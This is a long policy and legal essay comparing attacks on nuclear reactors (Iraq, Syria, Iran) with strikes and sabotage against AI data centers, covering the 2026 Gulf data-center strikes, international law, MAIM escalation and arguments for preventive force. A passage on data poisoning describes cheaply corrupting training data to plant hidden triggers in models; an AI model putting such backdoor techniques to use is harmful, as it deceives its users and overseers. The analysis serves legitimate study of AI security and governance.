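On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. But Iraq had belonged since 1970 to the NPT, which Israel had never joined, and it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. The IAEA testified that the inspections had been satisfactory.

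Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole system of inspections. It affirmed Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear technology. It also called on Israel to put its own facilities under inspection and to refrain from any such acts in the future "or threats thereof", so on paper the Council objected to deterrence by threat of attack as well as to the attack itself.

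Iraq's standing under the nonproliferation regime weakened Israel's position. Begin could cite the danger of an Iraqi bomb, but IAEA inspectors had found no breach. The head of the IAEA said the raid was also an attack on the agency's safeguards, since a country could now comply with the treaty and still lose its reactor.

The special legal protection for nuclear sites played little part in the UN Security Council's response to the attack on Osirak. Article 56 of the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations because such attacks could release radiation and kill many civilians. Osirak was a research reactor, and the Council relied on the UN Charter's general ban on the use of force. A data center would have even less claim to this kind of protection, because an attack on it would not release radiation.

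The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. Other governments could have concluded that a similar attack would bring only brief criticism at the United Nations.

Rules protecting nuclear facilities also had support from states that had broken them. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, causing minor damage, but later in its war with Iraq it backed an IAEA resolution against strikes on nuclear installations. Iraq continued to bomb Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr.

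### Syria, 2007

After Bush declined to act, Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor on September 6, 2007. Hardly anyone condemned the strike. A specialist news service, under the headline *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike*, reported that Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, believed the world had tacitly approved of it.

Syria belonged to the NPT, as Iraq had in 1981, but it had not told the IAEA about this reactor, only about a tiny research reactor near Damascus. A secret reactor, apparently built with North Korean help, looked much more like cheating than Osirak had, so the norm against acquisition may explain some of the silence.

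Israel and Syria also made it easy for others to say nothing about the raid. *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* (Weitz 2007) describes unusually strict Israeli military censorship. Israel at first would not admit to the raid, and in October it acknowledged only that it had hit a military target. Commentators thought Israel wanted to spare Syria's leaders pressure to retaliate. Syrian officials described the target as an empty warehouse, an agricultural facility and an abandoned army base, and a spokesman said the Israelis "didn't even kill a goat". Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

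Syria denied having a reactor, so it could not easily demand that the world condemn the reactor's destruction. Its Arab neighbors had little sympathy for it in any case, because of its ties to Iran and its interference in Lebanon. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of other governments' silence was approval. Israel did not publicly confirm what it had bombed until 2018, eleven years after the attack, when it no longer needed to justify the strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*, Benjamin Netanyahu said then that Israel had prevented Syria from developing a nuclear capability.

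Bush may also have overestimated the blowback. But he had been considering an open American attack, and so little followed Israel's strike partly because Israel kept it secret. Some American officials reportedly also thought the intelligence was too weak to justify a strike. A company or government caught conducting a secret intelligence recursion might hide the damage, as Syria did, because complaining would reveal the project.

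### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran was a member of the NPT in June 2025, but it had lost the protection that good standing had given Iraq. On June 12 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and just over a week later American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites there.

Russia and China condemned the attacks, as did many Muslim-majority countries. The IAEA's director general repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But before the American strikes, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had affirmed Israel's right to defend itself and declared that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. The Security Council did not pass a resolution like the one it passed in 1981, and the United States could have vetoed one.

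Supporters of the American strikes on Iran openly invoked the nonproliferation norm. Kroenig, in *The Trump Doctrine on Nuclear Nonproliferation Is Born*, praises the strikes as a precedent that will make other countries less likely to build an "illegal nuclear program". That phrase overstates how illegal Iran's program was. Iran had broken inspection rules, but American intelligence had judged in March that it was not building a weapon. A norm against having nuclear weapons thus helped to excuse an attack on the ability to make them. Similarly, a government might justify bombing a large data center by pointing to a norm against superintelligence.

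Commentators have also exaggerated how new the 2025 American strikes were. Lawfare calls them the first on operating nuclear facilities, but the United States had bombed Iraq's Tuwaitha research center in 1991, during the Gulf War. Kroenig says Washington had never before struck the nuclear facilities of a country with which it was not at war. But in January 1993, nearly two years after the Gulf War, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Baghdad for obstructing UN inspectors. That attack was closer than the 2025 strikes to what Robert Johnson had in mind, because Iraq was defying inspections that the Security Council had imposed.

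The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026, in which Iran struck data centers. The war is a poor test of either nuclear norm because it went far beyond nuclear sites, and governments that supported or condemned it may have been reacting to other parts of it. But it does show that the attacks of June 2025 had not settled the dispute.

### Whether attacks slow a program or drive it underground

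Governments might find attacks on nuclear programs easier to excuse if the attacks reliably ended those programs. The debate over whether they do is mostly about the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the case with the longest aftermath. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a covert weapons program where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite this and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

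Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel misread the purpose of the Osirak reactor when it bombed it. Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the raid, and the reactor was badly suited to a weapons program, according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, says that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how, in case it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not monitor. After the raid, Saddam Hussein increased the number of scientists and the funding at Tuwaitha tenfold. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* treats the raid as an example of what Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure.

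Fuhrmann views the wider record more favorably, citing evidence that past strikes delayed their targets' weapons programs. A defender of the Osirak raid could add that the slower route kept Iraq from finishing before 1991, when an American-led coalition bombed its facilities. But Israel could not have counted on Saddam provoking that war by invading Kuwait. Without the war, Iraq might have had a bomb by the mid-1990s. Nobody can know whether it would have had one sooner if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

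Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far a programme has advanced. A state with one reactor and little expertise may find rebuilding too expensive, particularly if foreign suppliers become unwilling to help. A state partway to making its own nuclear fuel might give up or continue, since an attack raises both the cost of a bomb and the desire for one. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a new reason to do so. Her example in 2011 was Iran, which she thought could make bomb material but whose leaders had not agreed to build a weapon.

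Syria belongs near the beginning of this range, and the leading AI powers near the end, because the United States and China have the engineers and much of the infrastructure to rebuild. Early attacks would probably accomplish more, as they did against chip supply in the 2026 simulation, but they are the hardest to justify because the target has not yet done anything that other governments recognize as wrong.

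### How each norm affected the other

The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons made attacks somewhat easier to justify, but only when other states could see that the target had breached it. Iraq had satisfied its inspectors, and every member of the Security Council condemned the attack on it. Syria had hidden its reactor and received little sympathy. After the IAEA found Iran in breach, governments' reactions to the attacks depended largely on how they already felt about Iran, Israel and the United States. Governments became more tolerant of attacks between 1981 and 2025. This could reflect a weakening norm against attacks or, equally, the worsening treaty records of the countries attacked, and three cases are too few to tell.

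Disapproval of attacks also made some difference. It was one reason the United States did not attack China's programme, and it mattered more to Indian leaders when they considered striking Kahuta and to Bush when he considered striking Syria. It did not stop Israel, whose leaders believed a hostile neighbour's bomb could destroy their country. Governments that feared a rival's superintelligence that much would probably behave more like Israel in 1981 than like the United States in 1964.

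The attacks mainly damaged inspections, which had made the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons enforceable. Iraq moved its weapons work out of inspectors' sight after 1981, Syria cleared away the evidence, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the June 2025 strikes. The norm itself proved more durable. Nearly every country still belongs to the NPT, and only nine have nuclear weapons. But after each attack, outsiders knew less about the programme they had wanted to stop, and the next government to consider an attack had less reliable evidence to justify it.

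## How is an attack on an AI facility judged today?

Governments have argued about attacks on nuclear facilities for half a century, but the first known deliberate military strikes on commercial data centers came only in March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran. Lawyers have judged those strikes mostly by rules that predate cloud computing. The same rules suggest how other states might judge a strike meant to stop a superintelligence bid, although nobody has yet attempted one.

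### The strikes of March 2026

Iran answered the American and Israeli attack with drones and missiles, some of them fired at neighboring countries. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) before sunrise on March 1. Both belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as March 2. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, leaves open whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data center or had a different target.

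The strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, lists a popular taxi and delivery app, two payment companies and the software firm Snowflake among the businesses that lost service. Banks also had outages. AWS advised its customers to move their work out of the region, and eleven days later its UAE sites were still not working normally. Iranian attacks damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain again in March and April. Pure DC, a British data center operator, paused all investment in the region after damage to one of its sites.

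American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed data centers in Tehran. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* says the forces hit at least two on March 5 in response to the AWS strikes. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes a March 11 strike on a data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Iranian army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. That strike disrupted soldiers' pay and online banking. These accounts may overlap, so the number of sites hit is uncertain.

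None of the attackers seems to have been trying to slow AI development. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to frighten off the foreign technology companies that Gulf states had courted, warn anyone supporting the American military, and disrupt daily life. It thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the United States or Israel used the AWS sites for military work. The strikes are therefore better evidence of how people judge the bombing of a data center in wartime than of how they would judge a peacetime attack on a project that the attacker considers dangerous.

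### What Iran said, and what others objected to

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iran later claimed the American military had used them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. On March 11 an outlet affiliated with the Guard published a list of 29 more targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The list included facilities of AWS, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. According to a Euronews report that SMEX cites, Iran picked most of the targets because they help develop AI or coordinate cloud services in the region.

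The form of Iran's excuse affects whether a norm against attacking data centers develops. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception. Claiming not to be bound by the rule would weaken it. Iran appealed to the existing exception in the law of war for buildings that an enemy uses for military purposes, and did not claim a general right to bomb data centers. But the rule protects very little if a belligerent can apply that exception to any large American cloud site on suspicion.

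Criticism of the strikes is similarly ambiguous. Iran bombed two countries that were hosting American forces, and a government could have objected to that in the same words if the drones had hit a port. Only an objection to the choice of target would be evidence of a norm against strikes on AI facilities.

In *Clouds of war* (2026), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) warns that when military and civilian work share a data center, a strike can interrupt services that civilians depend on. It adds that one country's military data may be stored in a neutral country, which could draw attackers far outside the original war. This is already a realistic possibility, since an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. UNIDIR does not condemn Iran or decide whether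 the strikes were lawful, but it asks governments and companies to work out what they expect of each other.

American officials were not stressing restraint either. On March 2 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement", and Moffet and Travers fear that such talk from the most powerful military will weaken what protection data centers have. If their account of the Tehran bombings is right, both sides in the war were treating data centers as ordinary targets within a week.

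### When a data center is a lawful target in war

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, whichever started it. It divides objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and attackers may target only the former. The definition of a military objective comes from the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition still binds them as customary law, which arises from what states regularly do and accept as an obligation.

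The definition of a military objective has two parts. An object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. For a data center, Klonowska and Schmitt think that use and purpose matter most, meaning what the military does there now and will do there later. They consider the first part easy to satisfy. A site that processes military intelligence or runs targeting software contributes to the fighting, while a site that only stores personnel files for park rangers does not. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target, because the particular building has to serve the military. The second part is harder to satisfy because a merely possible advantage does not count.

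These tests would protect some of the sites that matter most in a race to superintelligence. In Klonowska and Schmitt's reading, a data center is not a military objective just because it trained a model that the armed forces later deployed. A site training a general-purpose model with no military user should be at least as well protected, even during a war, because its contribution to the fighting is still hypothetical. A government project to build AI for weapons or military planning would have less protection, because planned military use can count toward making a site a military objective. Moffet and Travers add that a data center may become a target because it is inside a secure military area. A bidder that moves its project onto a military base to guard against sabotage could therefore make the project easier to attack legally.

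The attacker also has to find out what a data center does before attacking it. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, cites the duty in Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian if doubt remains, and the American military's manual has much the same rule. Complete certainty is not necessary, and Klonowska and Schmitt think the acceptable amount of doubt depends on the value of the target and on how many civilians would suffer from a mistake. But Iran's first explanation fails on any reading of the rule, because a state may not bomb a building to learn what it is for.

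Cloud computing makes military use unusually hard to verify. Providers do not publish lists of their customers, and they can shift work between sites without anyone outside noticing. The Pentagon usually requires its cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that the AWS sites in the Gulf stored much of it. They think that if the military used the sites at all, it more likely ran AI there, because distance slows systems that have to answer quickly. No public evidence shows that it did. If the sites had no military use and none was planned, the strikes were illegal.

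Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They think the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes and that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. They lack the information to say the same of the bombings in Tehran, but they think such strikes risk being unlawful.

A government that suspected a rival of starting an intelligence recursion could seldom confirm it from outside. If it could not tell the project from an ordinary chatbot service, it would have to presume the building was civilian and refrain from attacking it.

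### Buildings that soldiers and civilians share

Suppose one room of a data center runs software for aiming missiles and the other rooms hold hospital records. Most lawyers would say that the military use makes the entire building a military objective. The attacker must still respect proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm.

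States disagree about what to weigh. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building if an attacker cannot strike its parts separately, so they would not count the hospital's servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would. Under either view, the attacker has to consider people in or near the building who might die, and patients elsewhere who might be physically harmed when the hospital loses its records.

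The ICRC's approach could also affect which weapon an attacker chooses. Klonowska and Schmitt write that an attacker following this approach would have to consider a cyberattack if it could disable the missile software and spare the hospital. The attacker would then have a legal reason to move down the MAIM escalation ladder, from bombing toward cyberattack.

If the military keeps copies of its data at several sites, bombing one of them gains the attacker little, so even moderate harm to civilians may be excessive by comparison. Dispersing data this way can therefore give a data center some legal protection as well as a better chance of surviving an attack. It helps less when the attacker wants to destroy computing power, because a copy of the data does not replace the lost chips.

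Lawyers disagree on whether data is an object in its own right. If it isn't, wiping out a bank's records may count for less in law than smashing the computers that held them, even though losing the records would probably hurt the bank's customers more. The loss can also spread widely. Moffet and Travers cite a 2021 fire at a French company's data center in Strasbourg, which took down more than 3.6 million web pages. They argue that a missile cannot pick out the military servers in a mostly civilian building, so a strike may be indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, even when the military does use the site.

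### Force and threats of force in peacetime

A strike to stop a superintelligence bid would probably come in peacetime, so the attacker would first have to justify using force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The exceptions are consent from the state whose territory is involved, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defense against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. The United States and China would not consent to the bombing of their own data centers, and each could veto a resolution authorizing it, so a state that attacked either one would have to claim self-defense.

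In a 2024 book chapter summarized in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked what the United States could legally do to slow China's progress in AI. They concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, so the United States could not respond with force in self-defense. The same reasoning would bar China from using force against American AI projects.

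Corn and Jensen were writing about AI competition in general, not about a recursive self-improvement project that might give one state control of the others. Some supporters of a norm against superintelligence bids would say that such a project itself threatens every other country's survival. But the danger would still lie in what the finished system might do, and the requirement of an imminent attack exists largely to stop states from going to war over such dangers.

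A peacetime strike could also break the law of armed conflict. Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain started an armed conflict with each of them, according to Klonowska and Schmitt, and a missile fired at a rival's data center would do the same. The attacker would then have to show both that it had a right to use force and that the data center was a military objective. A strike on a commercial laboratory with no military work would probably fail both tests.

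The Charter's ban on threats is a bigger problem for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a particular use of force would be illegal, so is a declared readiness to use it. A state may warn that it will answer an invasion with force, because that would be self-defense. It has no comparable right to bomb a research project, so publishing an escalation ladder that includes missile strikes could itself be illegal, even if no strike follows.

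Governments often make legally dubious threats without being punished, and even a bombing can draw little protest, as Israel's 2007 strike on Syria did. But if other states wanted to condemn a strike on a data center, or the threat of one, they could cite the UN Charter's existing ban on the threat or use of force without needing a new norm.

### Sabotage that falls short of force

The law is much less clear about milder attacks. Corn and Jensen look mainly at data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data to make the model unreliable. They think this would rarely count as a use of force. Many lawyers say Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged Iranian centrifuges, but no state has officially taken that position.

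Sabotage without force can still violate the principle of non-intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think the saboteur's purpose is decisive. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate what China did, that might be coercion, but carefully designed operations that only impeded China's progress might not be. They conclude that no rule makes cyber sabotage illegal in itself, although they say they are not recommending it.

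On this test, MAIM's openness is a legal disadvantage. A government that announces it will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, in order to make the rival give up the bid, has more or less stated a coercive purpose. A government that secretly corrupts a dataset can claim a narrower aim, but it gives up most of the deterrent effect.

A state can sometimes take a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act in response to another state's illegal act. Corn and Jensen see little room for countermeasures against AI research, because it does not usually violate anyone's rights. A treaty against superintelligence bids could change this by making such bids illegal, but a norm that was not legally binding could not.

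In practice, states have long tolerated some peacetime sabotage. Corn and Jensen cite the German agents who blew up munitions in New York harbor in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, and the doctored software that Washington passed to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. However, Hickey and colleagues note that since 2015, UN expert and working groups have produced nonbinding norms under which states should not conduct cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. RUSI says that regulations in the European Union, Britain and the United States already treat data centers as critical or essential infrastructure. A cyberattack that brought down a public cloud would seem to break the UN norm. A data center that only trained models, the kind a saboteur would most want to reach, might fall outside the norm because it provides no service to the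 public.

### States that kept their freedom to intrude

Corn and Jensen's conclusion depends on the disputed question of whether breaking into another country's computers violates its sovereignty even if nothing else happens. Some governments say it does. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Masahiro Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, divides governments into three camps on this question. Kurosaki argues that the states with the most freedom to intrude on others' networks have left their own AI without legal protection.

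| What violates sovereignty | Who takes this view | Theft of model weights | Poisoning of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access | France, the African Union | Illegal | Illegal |
| Access that causes damage, loss of function or interference with government | Japan, most Western states | Not covered | Disputed, and hard to prove before the harm appears |
| No separate rule yet, so only coercion is illegal | Britain | Not covered | Not covered |

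The United States has avoided specifying when a cyber operation violates international law. Its 2021 statement says only that one may do so "in certain circumstances". Kurosaki's explanation is that American and British intelligence agencies routinely enter foreign networks without damaging them, and a rule against all unauthorized access would make that work illegal.

The same governments now describe AI as something they must protect. Britain's AI plan calls computing infrastructure "critical strategic assets". In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced model weights on national security grounds, though the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. In December 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica declaration, whose 24 signatories promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". A presidential order of June 2026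 told federal agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of AI systems.

If Chinese hackers stole the weights of an American model, the American government would struggle to say which rule they had broken. The theft would destroy nothing, and the model would keep working. It would not be coercion either, because it would not force the government to change any policy. Poisoning a model's training data raises a similar problem. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have corrupted part of the data behind major AI models for as little as $60. A model trained on such data can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so it may be impossible to prove any damage for months or years.

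Kurosaki's point matters because the victim has no right to take countermeasures without a violation. It can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or indict the hackers, as the United States has done for a decade, but these steps come after the loss. Its allies can take their own steps, but they have no shared legal finding on which to base a stronger joint response.

A supporter of MAIM faces a similar paradox. A government that wants to be able to sabotage a rival's project benefits from loose rules, while a government bidding for superintelligence benefits from strict ones. The United States, with the largest AI industry and very capable hackers, might want both. Kurosaki argues that it cannot put off the choice much longer, but does not say which it should choose.

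Kurosaki also thinks customary law is moving toward the strictest view, partly because the African Union's 55 members have endorsed it. Chinese and Russian hacking does not necessarily disprove this, since both governments deny the intrusions rather than claim a right to make them. But the states that intrude most have not accepted the rule, and custom depends heavily on the practice of the states whose interests are most affected. If the strict view prevailed, the law would prohibit more than even the wide version of the norm against strikes. Espionage through a rival's network, which is the first rung of the MAIM ladder, would be illegal, as would covert sabotage.

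All three camps agree that a missile strike on another country's territory violates its rights, so the law on physical attacks is already about as strict as a norm could make it. The law is less clear on cyber and covert methods.

### Proposals to protect data centers

SMEX takes the firmest position among those who want stronger protection. It says nobody should consider data centers lawful targets, and its director, Mohamad Najem, compares them to the electric grid and the sewers. But it also asks governments and companies to make sure that data centers "do not become lawful targets", and so concedes that military use could make them targets. It mainly demands that operators keep civilian and military work apart.

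Moffet and Travers also call for separating military from civilian computing, and they regard this as a legal duty. They think a state should not run its targeting software on computers that hospitals need, just as it may not put a munitions factory in a residential district. Buzatu cites South Korea's dedicated data center for its armed forces as an example to follow, and suggests an international process like the one that produced the Montreux Document, a 2008 statement of how existing law applies to private military companies. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many technology companies can currently separate military from civilian work, because military customers often buy the same commercial products as everyone else.

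Separating civilian from military data centers would give a narrow norm the clear boundary it lacks today. If everyone knew which data centers were civilian, an attack on one would be hard to excuse. Separation would also mark the others as military. A superintelligence project could end up on either side, since the leading AI companies sell to armies as well as to the public. If a government took over a company's project, it would move the project to the military side, which is less protected.

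An absolute ban would have drawbacks too. Buzatu points out that commercial data centers can have real military value, and a rule that ignored this would bar a belligerent from attacking something that was helping to kill its soldiers. It would also reward armies for hiding their software among hospital records. Emily Harding warns in the CSIS article that an adversary such as Iran or Russia is "unlikely to care" where the law draws its line.

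Harding therefore wants to deter attacks with threats. Under this proposal, the United States would announce that it will view an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, without naming the companies. It would answer the first test of this policy with "decisive force". Harding also wants the government to share more intelligence with these companies and consider insuring them against acts of war.

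This policy would protect American data centers without restraining the United States from attacking anyone else's. In the earlier model, it raises C, the material cost that a foreign attacker expects, and leaves S, the cost of condemnation, roughly unchanged. It would also conflict with MAIM, because Washington might declare a limited act of sabotage the start of a war, a mistake that a published escalation ladder is meant to prevent.

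Some proposals would adapt to the danger of attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the location of such sites as a strategic decision and discusses which systems can safely go to which countries. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic equivalent of the red cross, to mark the computer systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations. The emblem could help an attacker recognize some of the systems it must spare, but it would not protect a commercial AI company.

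UNIDIR hopes that the Global Mechanism, a UN forum on information technology that began work in 2026, will take up the protection of shared infrastructure. According to Kurosaki, the United States opposed creating a dedicated group on international law within the forum.

### The CNAS report and talk of bombing Chinese data centers

In late August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS published Jacob Stokes's report on the United States, China and AGI. Within two weeks, news sites in several countries were saying that an American expert wanted to bomb Chinese data centers. The reaction roughly shows how people judge a strike meant to stop an AI project rather than to win a war already under way.

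The executive summary of the CNAS report is milder than the headlines. It proposes the scenario exercise on a Chinese AGI project but does not mention strikes. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. It does not assume AGI would decide the contest, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power.

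Press accounts quote more aggressive passages. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". These quotations suggest that Stokes treated strikes as an option for officials to examine, and an exercise might just as well lead them to rule it out. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026) went further and said that the United States "should" bomb the data centers.

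The threshold in the report is lower than MAIM's, because Stokes was discussing AGI, or roughly human-level AI, while MAIM targets bids for superintelligence. A state that attacked at Stokes's threshold would act earlier and have a weaker case for attacking.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called such strikes extremely reckless. Hartung feared a war between two nuclear powers and objected to justifying an attack on data centers by what China might or might not do with them later. The second objection applies to preventive attacks in general, including one on a shipyard.

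Chinese commentators repeated Hartung's warning and added their own objections. Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from a nationalist news site, complained that the report used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. This comes closer to a norm against strikes because the complaint rests partly on the targets being civilian. A fuller version of the article, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that technological competition is no reason for war.

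Hu Xijin, a commentator and retired newspaper editor with a large online following, was more interested in retaliation. He thought the United States might attack if it expected China not to hit back. Hu (2026) wrote in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region. He also called for China to fire conventionally armed intercontinental missiles at targets in the United States. He wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready as soon as possible, so that American hard-liners would not dare even consider such an attack.

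Hu wrote as a private citizen and noted that officials do not discuss such scenarios in public. Still, an American planner would learn more from Hu's column about C than about S. Hu threatened severe retaliation for a strike on Chinese data centers, but he did not suggest that data centers are off-limits, and American ones were among the first targets he proposed to hit.

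## Would a norm against superintelligence bids make sabotage legitimate?

Critics of the CNAS report treated Chinese AI development as ordinary competition, so they saw bombing it as aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja instead call the bid for superintelligence the aggressive act and sabotage the defense against it. Other writers endorse force because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who builds it. If governments accepted either argument, a saboteur would face less condemnation (S in the earlier model). But neither argument establishes that every state that objects to a bid has a right to attack the bidder.

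### The act-of-war argument

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for superintelligence threatens the survival of every other state, whether the bidder comes to dominate them or loses control of its AI. They conclude that other states can consider the pursuit of such dominance an act of war, and that sabotage is self-defense, a "proportionate and justifiable response" to a rival that might otherwise escape nuclear deterrence. They predict that norms will shift to accept such sabotage, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many in 1930.

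Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the bidder is the one acting unilaterally and coercively. But the description can fit both sides, since a government that sabotages a foreign laboratory to make it stop work is coercing another state, even if that state has behaved badly. The real dispute is whether the coercion is justified, which depends mostly on whether a bid threatens other states' survival.

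In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that many gains from advanced AI will take years to have practical effects, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to produce goods. He adds that some fields, such as biology, may be too complex for even a hugely intelligent AI to master quickly. If so, a rival would have time to respond. It might protect itself as Mazarr recommends, by keeping up in AI research and hardening its own infrastructure. A state that can do that has a weak case that sabotage is necessary.

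States have not usually treated sole possession of a terrible weapon as an act of war. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted roughly four years. The Soviet Union did not go to war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the early American arsenal was too small to disarm the Soviet Union, whereas a superintelligence might disarm every rival at once. That is a good answer if superintelligence is as powerful as they expect, so the case for calling a bid an act of war is only as strong as the evidence for that forecast.

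The prediction about norms could come true without making sabotage right, and nuclear history only partly supports it. Under mutual assured destruction, governments came to accept the threat of retaliation, but first use of nuclear weapons became more shameful over the same years, although Dulles had expected opinion to adapt to strategy. On that precedent, governments might come to tolerate open planning for sabotage and still condemn whoever attacked first.

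### The extinction argument

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a moratorium that states would enforce by airstrike if necessary, and he defended that position again in 2026. He thinks nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than humanity, and that people may not live to learn from the first failure. He wants the specialized chips used for large AI systems kept in a limited number of data centers and supervised by an international authority. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored site, he argues, the other powers should warn it and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept that risk.

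*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban could restrain a government that disagreed with it. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, they would announce that they regarded any attempt as a threat to their lives and would defend themselves. Even a leader who thought they were wrong would probably not want to test them. The supplement accepts limited military action if other pressure fails, and even war if the target chooses to escalate.

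The argument holds only if the danger is very high. The supplement concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but says the real odds are far worse. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, which is much closer to the reckless state's gamble than to certain death. Imposing even that risk on the rest of the world would be a terrible wrong, but governments that believed the 10 percent figure could reasonably disagree about whether preventing the risk was worth a war between nuclear powers.

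*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* also cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a treaty. The precedent is weak because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty does not authorize its members to bomb one another and the Security Council had not approved the strike. Many governments did not see the strike as law enforcement. The case is better evidence that a powerful state can use force in the name of a norm and escape serious punishment.

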